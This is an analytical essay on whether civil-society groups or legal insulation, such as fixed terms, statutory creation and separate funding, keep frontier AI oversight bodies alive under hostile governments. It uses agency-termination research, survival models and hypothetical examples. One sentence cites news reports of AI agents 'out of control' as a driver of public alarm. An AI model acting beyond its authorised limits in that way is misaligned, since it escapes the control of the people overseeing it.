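# Civil society, political insulation and the durability of frontier AI oversight

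## What durable oversight means and how it can be measured

Governments set up public bodies to oversee industries whose failures can hurt outsiders, such as drug making, banking, aviation and, in the past few years, the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these bodies outlast the politicians who founded them by decades, while others lose their powers, staff or legal existence when a government that dislikes their work takes office. There are two competing explanations for why some survive hostile governments. One is that organised groups such as unions, consumer organisations and watchdogs make it politically damaging to attack the agency. The other is that fixed terms of office, separate funding and similar legal rules partly protect the agency from political control.

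Both explanations can be true at once, but they call for different preparations. A well-drafted AI agency with no supporters outside government is fragile if durability depends mostly on civil society groups, but it can survive if durability depends mostly on legal design.

### Legal existence and working capacity

An oversight institution is a public body, statute or binding agreement that gives someone outside an AI developer the power to inspect, restrict or penalise that developer. A one-off order does not count. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks through informal negotiation. The order left no new body or rule for a later government to keep or abolish.

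Oversight is durable when the institution responsible for it still legally exists and can still do its work after the government that created it has left office. An agency that performs well under its founders has therefore not yet been shown to be durable.

Termination is the formal abolition or fundamental reorganisation of an agency, so measuring it requires a rule for which reorganisations are fundamental. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes how a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. In 1995 Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its personnel and most of its functions. It ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency but moved most of the staff and functions into the US Geological Survey, which survived. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions,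 or if its name, location and function all change. A new name alone does not count, and neither does the transfer of a whole agency into a larger one.

Other researchers define termination differently. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve articles and concluded that the definitions differ too much for the results to be combined. One study counted a name change as a termination, while another counted only full abolition. Kuipers and her co-authors also noticed that studies that explain termination by political control tend to count more kinds of change as terminations than studies that explain it by the organisation's own characteristics. Two published termination rates may therefore differ mainly because they rest on different definitions.

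Supporters of a policy can gain even when the agency carrying it out is terminated. When the US government replaced four narcotics agencies with a single drug enforcement agency, supporters of tougher enforcement got more of what they wanted. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, still counts such cases as terminations because he measures how long an organisational structure lasts, not how long the government performs the function.

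The opposite error, counting a hollowed-out agency as surviving, is worse for this question. Hollowing out means leaving an agency in law while removing the staff, money, leaders or enforcement that let it act. A hypothetical Model Inspection Office has 200 employees and a statute that lets it test AI models before release and fine their developers. Each inspection takes ten people three months, so the Office can do 80 a year. A new government leaves the statute alone, appoints no director and dismisses 180 people. The remaining 20 can do at most eight inspections a year, and fewer in practice because they also have administrative work. A dataset of terminations would still record the Office as surviving, and its survival would count as evidence that any legal protections in its statute worked.

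*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how a US president can weaken an agency by leaving posts empty, sidelining experts, moving resources elsewhere, loading it with busywork and damaging its reputation. Repealing a rule normally requires a public procedure that courts can review, but weakening an agency in these ways mostly does not. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make decisions, exempts agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements. Other statutes are meant to protect the civil service, limit the use of temporary officials and stop presidents from withholding funds, but Freeman and Jacobs find that presidents can work around them.

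Comparing agencies by whether they were abolished gives a skewed picture of durability. If insulation makes abolition harder, a hostile government has a reason to weaken the agency instead, and a count of abolitions will overstate how well insulation protects oversight. The count will also overstate the effect of organised groups if they rally against an abolition bill but overlook a hiring freeze.

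A usable measure of durability needs two records. The first is the date, if any, on which the legal mandate ended. The second tracks staff, budget, permanent leadership, inspections and penalties over time, relative to their levels before the change of government and to the size of the industry. An AI office that keeps 50 testers while the number of frontier models doubles has half as many testers per model. A fall in fines can mean either weaker enforcement or better compliance, so output figures need careful interpretation. There is no obvious threshold at which a budget cut becomes hollowing out, so borderline cases require judgement.

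### Who counts as civil society

Civil society here means organised groups independent of the state and of the regulated firms. *AI Governance* (2025), a report from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, uses the term more broadly to include academics, whistleblowers and other individuals. The narrower sense suits this question better because the explanation depends on which groups already have members, money and staff when an agency comes under attack.

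Unlike the other groups, unions can strike, and their contracts can bind an employer whether or not a regulator is paying attention. Dues also give them an income that does not depend on a foundation's current interests.

A watchdog is a group whose main work is to monitor firms or regulators and publish or litigate what it finds. In November 2023 Amnesty International and AI Forensics, which runs technical investigations of algorithms, published a report on TikTok's recommendation system and its possible effects on teenagers. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Renaissance Numérique cites this as an example of advocacy, though the sequence alone does not establish that the report prompted the proceedings. Fire-alarm oversight relies on outside groups like these to notice problems and alert legislators or courts.

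Membership advocacy groups, such as consumer associations, can mobilise voters, so a legislator who ignores their briefing papers may still worry about the voters they can reach. Expert institutes can inform policy by testing models or drafting legal text, but they have few members to mobilise. Many organisations combine several roles. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, has a large membership and also litigates. In 2020 it joined other groups in suing the facial recognition company Clearview AI under Illinois privacy law.

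A group's influence also depends on the stage of policymaking. Participants in Renaissance Numérique's 2024 workshops said civil society has many ways to influence an institution while it sets its agenda, few when it votes, and more again when it reviews the results. These are practitioners' impressions, but they suggest that a group that did a great deal to get an AI law onto the agenda may have little influence over a later vote to repeal it.

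### Insulation is a matter of degree

Insulation means the design features that limit elected politicians' control of an agency. The table lists the main ones in the United States, drawing on Lewis's 2004 article and Datla and Revesz's *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013).

| Feature | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Creation by statute | Abolishing or redesigning the agency by presidential order |
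| Fixed terms of office | Replacing the whole leadership after an election |
| For-cause removal protection | Dismissing an official except for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty |
| Party-balanced board | Filling every seat with political allies |
| Separate funding, or exemption from White House budget review | Applying pressure through the budget |
| Authority to conduct its own lawsuits | Steering its court cases through the Department of Justice |

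A fixed term sets when a job ends, while for-cause protection, the feature at issue in the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, governs whether the president may end it sooner. The two are easy to conflate, and Lewis concedes in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, a reply to critics, that he did so in his earlier book.

American lawyers have usually classified agencies as either independent or executive. Datla and Revesz searched the founding statutes for seven signs of independence and found no feature that every supposedly independent agency shares, not even for-cause removal protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has no explicit removal clause, while the Office of Special Counsel, usually classed as an executive agency, has one. Datla and Revesz therefore propose a continuum. Selin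 (2015) quantified that idea in *What Makes an Agency Independent?* by coding 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies. Her 2013 working paper of the same title estimates independence on two scales, one for limits on who can fill the key posts and one for limits on political review of the agency's policies, so an agency can score high on one and low on the other.

*The independence of regulatory authorities*, a survey of the evidence on European regulators, finds that independence on paper does not always go together with independence in practice. The practical question, as Jamison (2026) puts it in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, is how much political pressure the features of independence can withstand.

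Most measures of agency independence, including the one in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, consider only independence from politicians. But a regulator can also be captured, meaning that a group it deals with, usually the regulated industry, steers it towards that group's interests. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Rachel Barkow argues that fear of capture has often been the real motive for creating independent agencies, and that their traditional features often give too little protection against it. An AI regulator could be well out of a president's reach and still depend on AI developers for expertise and for its staff's future jobs.

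### Why November 2022 is the dividing line

Determining whether organised groups help sustain oversight requires knowing which groups were there first. This reference classes groups as pre-deployment if they were active before November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. The cutoff is this reference's own choice, not an established period in the literature. It is imperfect because frontier developers and their critics both existed before 2022, and because a long-established organisation can be new to the issue. A union founded a century ago, for example, may have first discussed AI in 2024.

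Still, timing can rule out some causes. A consumer group active in 2015 could have helped bring about a 2025 AI law, although being active earlier does not show that it did. An institute founded in 2026 to advise on compliance with that law could not have helped bring it about, and may exist because of it.

### Three obstacles to inference

Reverse causation continues long after an agency's founding. Constituency support, the backing an agency gets from organised groups that benefit from its work, can result from an agency's long life as well as explain it. Agencies can win allies over time by handing out grants, seating groups on advisory committees and opening complaint procedures that create work for lawyers and campaigners.

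A shared cause could also produce a correlation between advocacy groups and durable oversight. Suppose a chemical plant explodes. The neighbours organise, parliament creates an inspectorate, and both flourish for twenty years because people remember the explosion. The size of the neighbours' group would correlate with the inspectorate's survival even if the group never did anything for it. AI oversight in 2026 is exposed to this problem. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes growing public anxiety over reports of AI agents out of control. Such alarm can both lead people to join advocacy groups and help bills pass through a legislature.

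The effect of insulation on an agency's durability can be hard to separate from the effect of political support. According to a theory that Lewis defends against his critics, when Congress's preferences differ from the president's and its majority is large enough to act, it insulates the agencies it creates. Such an agency may last because that majority stays strong, but a later researcher may wrongly credit its leaders' fixed terms.

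The easiest mistake is to study only agencies that survived, because abolished ones are harder to find. Herbert Kaufman, whose 1976 book opened this field, examined agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. As Lewis points out, an agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973 could never enter that sample. When Lewis followed agencies from their creation, starting in 1946, he found that most had ended by 1997. Researchers studying civil society could make the same mistake. A historian who picks five celebrated regulators will probably find campaigners behind each of them. The informative cases are regulators that were abolished despite having campaigners behind them and regulators that lasted without any.

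Statisticians deal with part of this by using the hazard rate, the chance that an agency that has survived to a given age is terminated in the next period. If 200 agencies reach age five and ten of them are terminated during the following year, the hazard at age five is 5 per cent. The calculation can use data on every agency for as long as it is observed, even if it still exists when the study ends. It does not correct for reverse causation or shared causes.

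### Frontier AI oversight bodies by age

For AI the difficulty is that almost nothing has had time to fail. In early December 2026 the main bodies and laws stood as follows:

- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is three years old.
- The US federal testing centre, announced the same month, is also three. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
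- The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, or two years and four months.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, passed a little over a year ago, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note. It took effect in January 2026.
- The White House's Super Intelligence Force is a few weeks old. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
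- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator has already opened registration for large developers, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) dates the announcement of the enforcement unit to 17 November.
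- Illinois has enacted a law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its annual independent audits begin in 2028, as Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, explains.

Whether the American centre ended this year depends on the definition of termination. It did if any change of name counts, but under Lewis's rule a new name alone does not. Neither definition covers the problems ABC News reports, that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

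The British and American testing bodies have outlived the governments that founded them, but both began by testing models with developers' voluntary cooperation. They meet the definition of an oversight institution only where a law or binding agreement gives them power over a developer. SB 53 imposes legal duties, but the governor who signed it is still in office. The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would create a regulator able to block dangerous models without overriding stronger state rules. Congress has passed none of them. Everything on the list is well short of ten years old, the median agency lifetime in Lewis's 2004 data, so most of the evidence on what makes oversight last has to come from older institutions.

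## Theories of why organised groups or legal insulation would make oversight last

Legislators who set up an agency know that their opponents may one day control it. The two best-known explanations of how they respond both date from 1989 and concern the agency's legal design. The case for organised groups has to be pieced together from separate lines of work on other questions, such as how Congress supervises officials and how to stop regulators growing too close to firms.

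### Locking in a policy before losing power

In his 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, the political scientist Terry Moe starts from the uncertainty of elections. As Lewis summarises the argument, interest groups reward legislators less for a policy they expect to be short-lived. A union that expects the next government to scrap a safety rule, for example, has less reason to campaign for the party that passed it. A coalition that fears losing power therefore tries to make its policy hard to undo by giving officials fixed terms, requiring boards to include both parties and writing detailed statutes. These rules also limit the coalition's own control while it governs, so a coalition that felt sure of staying in power would have less reason to adopt them.

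McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat such rules as part of a bargain between politicians who do not trust one another. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but each has an incentive to steer the agency its own way once the law has passed, so none can credibly promise not to. Suppose Congress wants an office that inspects AI models and fines developers who hide dangerous results. The president is willing to sign the bill, but could later tell the office never to issue a fine. Congress has more reason to pass the bill if the statute defines when a fine is due and lets a court enforce that rule. On this account, the parties might never agree to create the agency unless it had some insulation.

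Investors have a similar worry about governments, which economists call the hold-up problem. A company cannot take back a power station it has built, so a regulator can cut the prices the company may charge and expect it to keep running the plant. Jamison argues that independent regulation reduces this problem by tying decisions to law, procedure and judicial review, and that firms invest more as a result. If he is right, regulated companies can have their own reasons to defend an insulated regulator, so its survival is not necessarily due to civil society.

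Lewis objects to both 1989 explanations. Moe's coalition insulates its agency because it fears that its opponents will win an election, but opponents who win can also change the law that insulates the agency. They can change the procedures in the other account too. Lewis accepts that American rules make legislation hard to pass, so a change of party does not always bring a change of policy. But he had found in earlier work that electoral turnover sharply raises the rate at which agencies end, and he concludes that creating an agency by statute is not enough to protect it.

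### When a legislature ends an agency

Lewis's own explanation takes account of what Congress wants as well as what it can do. Abolishing an agency takes votes, time and bargaining, so Congress will put up with an agency that it somewhat dislikes. Drawing on joint work with Daniel Carpenter, Lewis puts the limit of its tolerance at the point where the harm from the agency's policy equals the cost of getting rid of it. A legislature therefore ends an agency when

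L > C,

where L is the loss that the agency's policy causes the pivotal legislator and C is the cost of ending the agency. The pivotal legislator is the one whose vote decides whether an abolition bill passes. Lewis uses the median member of Congress, the one in the middle when all the members line up from left to right. The president's veto adds another hurdle in the United States. As McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation*, points out, an agency may be able to keep its policy by pleasing a single player who can block legislation.

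Suppose the hypothetical Model Inspection Office enforces AI regulation at 60 on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, the pivotal legislator prefers 50, and the cost of abolition, C, is equivalent to 25 points. L, the gap between the Office's position and the legislator's, is 10, so the Office is safe. After an election the pivotal legislator prefers 30. L rises to 30, which exceeds C, and the legislature abolishes the Office. A better-protected statute or the anger of organised groups could have saved it by adding another 10 points to C.

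Some forms of insulation work by raising C. To end an agency based on a statute, opponents must win over committees and majorities in both chambers of Congress, as well as the president. If a president created the agency by order, a later president can often end it alone. From 1945 to the early 1980s, presidents at times had authority to submit reorganisation plans that took effect unless Congress stopped them in time. Congress exempted some agencies, so a president could abolish them only by getting a bill passed.

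Fixed terms and party-balanced boards do little to make abolition harder, and Lewis argues that they work mainly by keeping L small. The views of the median member of Congress change more slowly than those of successive presidents, so an agency that presidents cannot easily redirect should stay closer to what Congress wants. In the earlier example, the pivotal legislator prefers 50 before the election. If a new president appointed a director who enforced at 90, L would jump to 40 and Congress would abolish the Office. A board with members from both parties might instead hold enforcement near 60, a level at which Congress would leave the Office alone.

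The evidence for this second mechanism is incomplete because Lewis had no measure of each agency's policy. He assumed that insulated agencies' policies were closer to what Congress wanted, and tested only whether those agencies lasted longer. The mechanism also depends on Congress disagreeing with the president. If both turn against AI regulation, a board that preserves the old policy keeps L high, and the Office's survival then depends on C.

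### How organised groups change the calculation

The most direct way for organised groups to protect an agency is to raise C. Lewis cites an argument by Moe and Michael Caldwell about two-party parliamentary systems, where formal structures offer little protection because a new majority can easily rewrite the law. Politicians there instead try to make a policy last by delivering its benefits early, spreading them across many groups of voters and organising the people who gain from it. A law that gave workers a right to challenge dismissal by an AI system would create such beneficiaries. Repeal would take the right away from people who had already used it, and their union could tell them who had voted for repeal.

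This argument can explain why an agency's survival depends on its work as well as its founding statute. *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison, 1995) builds on the work of the political scientist Francis Rourke and treats constituency support and expertise as an agency's two basic resources. How much an agency gets out of them depends on its leaders and on its staff's commitment to the mission. One comparison, taken from a study of seven American agencies, is between the Forest Service and the Bureau of Reclamation, which develops water supplies. The Bureau, which worked in a limited part of the country and lacked the Forest Service's political support, was less able to adapt when a 1969 environmental law put new demands on both. An AI inspectorate that tests a few models for rare catastrophic risks might have the same weakness, because few voters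 would notice its work.

Groups can also supply legislators with information. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. They can look for misconduct themselves, which is police-patrol oversight, or wait for affected groups to complain, which is fire-alarm oversight. McCubbins later explained that legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because they spend less time searching, know somebody cares about the problem, and can claim credit with that person for fixing it. They also do not need to master the technical details of the agency's work, which would be a considerable advantage in a field like AI testing.

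Legal procedure makes the alarms possible. The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to announce that they are considering a new policy, take comments, respond to the evidence and keep a public record. An interested group can follow the process and complain to a legislator at any stage before the decision is final. Such complaints could affect an agency's durability in two ways. A complaint that brings the agency back towards what legislators want reduces L. A complaint about unfilled posts or abandoned inspections could expose hollowing out while there is still time to reverse it. The Act helps less with this second kind of complaint because its procedures mostly do not cover staffing.

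McCubbins and Schwartz were explaining how Congress controls agencies, and an alarm can hurt an agency as well as protect it. AI developers can complain that an inspector is too strict, and they can pay for more lawyers than a consumer group can. McCubbins gives an example of how procedure can add to that advantage. Congress originally required the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to have outside groups write its safety rules, but the work cost more than the Commission could cover, so only groups willing to pay the difference took part.

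An alarm also works only if legislators respond to it. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that political scientists know much less about why individual legislators intervene than about the formal mechanisms of control. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, Moe argues that legislators concern themselves with an agency only when they have an electoral reason to. By that reasoning, a watchdog that documents the collapse of an AI inspectorate may achieve nothing until another group makes the collapse matter to voters.

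In some places there may be nobody to raise the alarm. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, that watchdogs follow them less closely and that the state-level press covering them is shrinking. The American laws on frontier AI are state laws, so fewer people may watch over them than would watch over a federal law, unless AI attracts far more attention than most matters that states regulate.

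### A third seat at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose tripartism, which gives an outside group a formal part in regulation from the start. Complaints, by contrast, usually come after something has gone wrong. They argue that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture the regulator. Braithwaite's earlier study with Peter Grabosky of 96 Australian agencies found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Those findings could reflect capture or productive cooperation. A frontier AI regulator would probably meet most of those conditions, since it would deal with a handful of developers and need staff who understand their models.

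Ayres and Braithwaite build on John Scholz's example of a factory that has to cut its sulphur pollution. The table gives the tons of sulphur removed each year and the yearly cost to the firm.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pursues the goal of the rules | 100 tons, 2 million dollars | 125 tons, 4 million dollars |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, 1 million dollars | 75 tons, 3 million dollars |

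The firm saves a million dollars by evading, and the regulator gets another 25 tons removed by insisting on every rule, whatever the other side does. A single encounter therefore ends with 75 tons removed at a cost of 3 million dollars, although both sides would prefer 100 tons at 2 million. If they expect to meet many more times, and each answers the other's bad behaviour in kind, they can settle on the better outcome.

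Capture undermines this arrangement because the regulator stops retaliating. Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured regulator as one that gives some weight, α, to the firm's payoff and the rest to the public's. Suppose that, on a common scale, unpunished evasion is worth 5 to the firm and 0 to the public, while a fight over every rule is worth 1 to each. The regulator then gets 5α from letting the firm evade and 1 from fighting. It prefers to let the firm evade once α passes 0.2, so in this example a regulator can stop enforcing while still giving most of the weight to the public.

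Under tripartism, a public interest group has the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute under the statute as the regulator can. The group can then punish evasion even when a captured regulator will not, and embarrass the regulator for failing to act. In a unionised workplace, for example, elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, receive the inspection report and could take enforcement action themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite note that most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines.

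Tripartism mainly protects against a regulator losing its ability to enforce the law. If a hostile government fills an AI regulator with friends of the industry, a group with its own right to sue can still get part of the law enforced. Tripartism may also make the agency harder to abolish, since the group would lose its seat and so has a reason to oppose abolition.

Firms might also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would counter this by letting groups compete for the seat and candidates compete to lead each group, and by giving all the groups' members access to information about regulatory deals. They concede that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base or source of information, and that their case for it is purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest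 groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

### Ten years of risk

Small differences in yearly risk compound over time. An agency with an 8 per cent chance of termination each year has a 43 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.92 to the power of 10). If either kind of protection halves the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the chance of survival rises to 66 per cent.

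The table adds a yearly chance of hollowing out. Its figures are invented, and they assume that the risks stay constant and that a hollowed-out agency never recovers.

| Case | Yearly risk of termination | Yearly risk of hollowing out | Exists in law after ten years | Exists and still works after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8% | 5% | 43% | 26% |
| Protection against termination only | 4% | 5% | 66% | 40% |
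| The same, but opponents turn to hollowing out | 4% | 9% | 66% | 26% |
| Protection against both | 4% | 2.5% | 66% | 52% |

The last three cases look the same in a record of terminations, but when opponents hollow out agencies instead of terminating them, the protection does not increase the number of working agencies.

Which case applies depends on how hard it would be for a hostile president to weaken the agency. A statute that makes an agency difficult to abolish does not by itself make it harder to leave posts empty. Fixed terms and separate funding help more because they directly protect an agency's leaders and money. Ellison describes how the Los Angeles water board keeps its revenue in its own fund and spends it without the approval of the mayor or the city council. Elected officials could still abolish the fund and force the board to seek council approval for its spending. Organised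 groups can also make it harder for a president to weaken an agency without abolishing it, but they first have to notice that this is happening.

Hollowed-out agencies can sometimes recover. Ayres and Braithwaite report that by 1982, early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. After a backlash, enforcement in 1984 was 30 per cent above the 1977 level. An agency that keeps its legal mandate through a hostile period can be rebuilt without a new law, so protection against abolition has some value even when it does not prevent hollowing out.

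### Why the defenders may not turn up

The case for organised groups assumes that the people who benefit from oversight will organise to defend it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* is the standard reference on why they often do not. Suppose an AI safety rule is worth two dollars a year to each of 50 million people and costs each of five developers 15 million dollars a year. The public gains 100 million dollars and the developers lose 75 million, so the rule is worth having. But few people will spend an afternoon defending two dollars, especially when they would keep the benefit if others did the work, while each developer has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist. McCubbins adds that groups that fail to take part in an agency's decisions are also less likely to become an electoral force, so legislators risk little by ignoring them. *Politics of Unregulation* describes a bleaker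 view, reached by many economists, that regulation mostly serves some politically powerful group at the public's expense.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that laws threatening business interests rarely pass unless an interest group pushes for them, so a group will usually be available to help enforce such a law. Their argument applies better to passing the law than to defending it ten years later, when the campaigners may have moved on. An older union or consumer association that formed for other reasons has an advantage because it already has members and a way to pay its staff, so it can turn to AI without starting again. This is the best theoretical reason to expect pre-deployment groups to matter more than groups founded around a new AI law, though they may not make AI a priority.

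Influential advocates can also endanger an agency by pulling its policy away from what the legislature wants. In the earlier example, the Office enforced at 60, the new pivotal legislator preferred 30, and support from organised groups raised C from 25 to 35, which was enough to save the Office. Suppose those groups also persuade the Office to enforce at 75. L rises from 30 to 45, which exceeds C, so the legislature abolishes the Office. The political scientist Theodore Lowi, whose work McCubbins discusses, warned that giving an agency a narrow jurisdiction reduces the number of groups able to contest its policy. His warning was about special interests in general, so it applies to safety advocates as well as to industry.

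Whether groups can keep defending oversight may also depend on who funds them. Fraussen's *The Visible Hand of the State* traces the history of a Belgian environmental federation founded in 1971. Its founders came from the political and business establishment and relied heavily on corporate donations. As the federation became more critical of nuclear power, the energy industry withdrew its support. The national body folded in 1979 because of money troubles, disagreements over strategy and language differences, although its Flemish branch carried on. Fraussen argues that government support can greatly improve a group's chances of survival but usually comes with conditions, which shape the group's strategy and structure more than its mission.

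An agency under attack may need its allies to use a particular strategy, such as suing the government. A subsidised group might remain committed to AI safety but decide against suing the government that funds it. A government that wants to weaken the regulator can also cut the regulator's budget and the group's grant in the same year. A watchdog with a single large private donor runs a similar risk.

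### Whether an agency needs both

Insulation and organised support can both add to C in the termination condition. Either can therefore substitute for the other when the legislature is mildly hostile, but an agency facing stronger opposition may need both. With the pivotal legislator at 30, the Office needed only one of them. If the legislator had preferred 20, L would have been 40. The Office would then have needed both protections to survive, because one would have left C at 35 and both would have raised it to 45.

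Moe and Caldwell's argument also implies that organised groups and legal insulation are substitutes. Politicians rely on formal structures where laws are hard to change and on organised beneficiaries where laws are easy to change. Organised support should therefore matter more to AI oversight in Britain, where a government with a solid majority can usually pass its bills, than in the United States.

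Other theories treat organised groups and legal insulation as complements. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast point out in a 1987 article, quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, that administrative procedures leave constituents and courts to bear some of the costs of enforcement. A right to comment or sue protects nothing unless someone uses it, and a group without such rights may not find out what the agency is doing until it is too late. Under tripartism the two depend on each other even more, because the statute gives the group its power and the group helps enforce the statute.

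Insulation can also leave an agency with fewer allies. Ellison argues that agencies that avoid accountability deny themselves an important source of power, because they also build support through their dealings with clients and congressional committees. An AI regulator with its own income would not need to persuade legislators of its value every year, so few of them might know what it did when a repeal bill arrived. Bans on private contact can have a similar effect. According to McCubbins, one advantage of such bans is that they deter an agency from making secret deals with a constituency that it might mobilise against Congress or the president. This helps legislators keep control but makes it harder for the agency to recruit defenders.

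Some forms of insulation therefore rely on outside groups more than others do. A ban on dismissing an official without cause needs little from them as long as the courts uphold it, because the official can sue. Jamison suggests that if such protections weaken, Congress could compensate with clearer statutes, stricter procedures and more disclosure. These substitutes rely more on outsiders, who have to read the disclosures, notice when the agency breaks its own procedures and take the case to a legislator or a court.

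## How long agencies survive, and what insulation adds

Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never end. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency is in most danger just after its founding and grows safer as it builds ties with the groups it serves. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976) seemed to support the belief that agencies last, but its sample left out every agency that the government both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973.

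If the government had founded 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960, the sample would include the 40 survivors but none of the 60 that closed. About 15 per cent of the agencies that already existed in 1923 had ended by 1973, more than twice the rate for the whole sample (27 of 421).

Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which are run by cabinet secretaries. Lewis cites research by Kenneth Meier suggesting that regulators inside departments work in a friendlier environment than independent commissions do. Leaving out the commissions may therefore have further lowered the death rate he found.

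### Following agencies from their creation

Lewis's 2004 article avoids the problem by following 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them (59 per cent) had ended. Lifespans ranged from a tenth of a year to 52 years, with a median of ten years and a mean of 14.5. These lifespan figures appear to include agencies that still existed in 1997, so a typical agency probably lasts longer than ten years. Lewis's 2002 article, which uses almost the same data, puts the share that ended at 62 per cent, but its own counts (251 of 426) also come to 59 per cent.

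The two researchers' results are easier to compare as yearly risks. Kaufman's group lost 15 per cent of its agencies over fifty years, or about 0.3 per cent a year. Lewis's main analysis has 250 endings in 6,376 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), or 3.9 per cent a year. Some of the difference may be real, because the agencies Kaufman followed from 1923 had already survived whatever dangers they faced before then.

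Lewis identified terminated agencies by applying his definition of termination to the list of agencies ended since 1933 in an appendix of the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies. He counted an agency as new only if it had a new name and functions that no earlier agency had performed. The Social Security Administration became independent in 1994, but Lewis did not count it as new because it kept its name.

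He left out advisory commissions, educational and research institutions, and offices too small for the *Manual* to list. A small AI testing centre inside a larger agency might therefore never appear in a dataset like this one, so closing it would not affect the measured death rate.

### Turning legal features into years of life

Agency lifetimes are very uneven, with many short ones and a few that last for decades. Lewis therefore models the natural logarithm of an agency's lifetime, which brings the long lives closer to the short ones, and assumes that the logarithms follow a bell curve. This is called a log-normal model. With T for the lifetime in years, it has the form

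ln T = 2.26 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + 1.39ε.

Each x is 1 if the agency has a given feature and 0 if not, and each b is that feature's coefficient. The last term covers everything else that affects how long an agency lasts, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an agency that still existed in 1997, the model uses only the fact that it had survived until then.

A coefficient of b adds b to the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, which multiplies the lifetime by e^b, where e is about 2.72. An agency with none of the features in the model has a median life of e^2.26, or 9.6 years. If Congress creates the agency by statute, the coefficient of 0.49 multiplies the median by 1.63, to 15.6 years.

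The table shows the main coefficients. The last column gives an approximate 95 per cent range for each multiplier, calculated from Lewis's standard errors.

| Feature | Coefficient | Multiplies median life by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Party balance | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 |
| Bypass of White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11.4 |
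| Board or commission in charge | -0.69 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Regulatory work | 0.94 | 2.6 | 1.4 to 4.7 |

The negative coefficient for commissions matters because lawmakers usually give fixed terms and party balance to commissions. Of the 59 agencies with fixed terms, only 11 had a single head. For a commission with both protections, the coefficients add up to 0.90 (0.43 for fixed terms, 1.16 for party balance and −0.69 for being a commission), so its median life is about 2.5 times that of a single-headed agency with neither. For a commission with fixed terms but no party balance, the total is −0.26, so its median life is about a quarter shorter than that of the same single-headed agency. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because many reports on presidential management have criticised them as slow, inefficient and unable to plan.

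The same model can compare designs for the hypothetical Model Inspection Office. Each design below is for a regulator that goes through normal budget review and has none of the model's other features.

| Design | Median life | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by presidential order, single head | 24 years | 74% |
| Created by statute, single head | 40 years | 84% |
| Created by statute, commission without protections | 20 years | 69% |
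| Created by statute, commission with fixed terms | 31 years | 79% |
| Created by statute, commission with fixed terms and party balance | 98 years | 95% |

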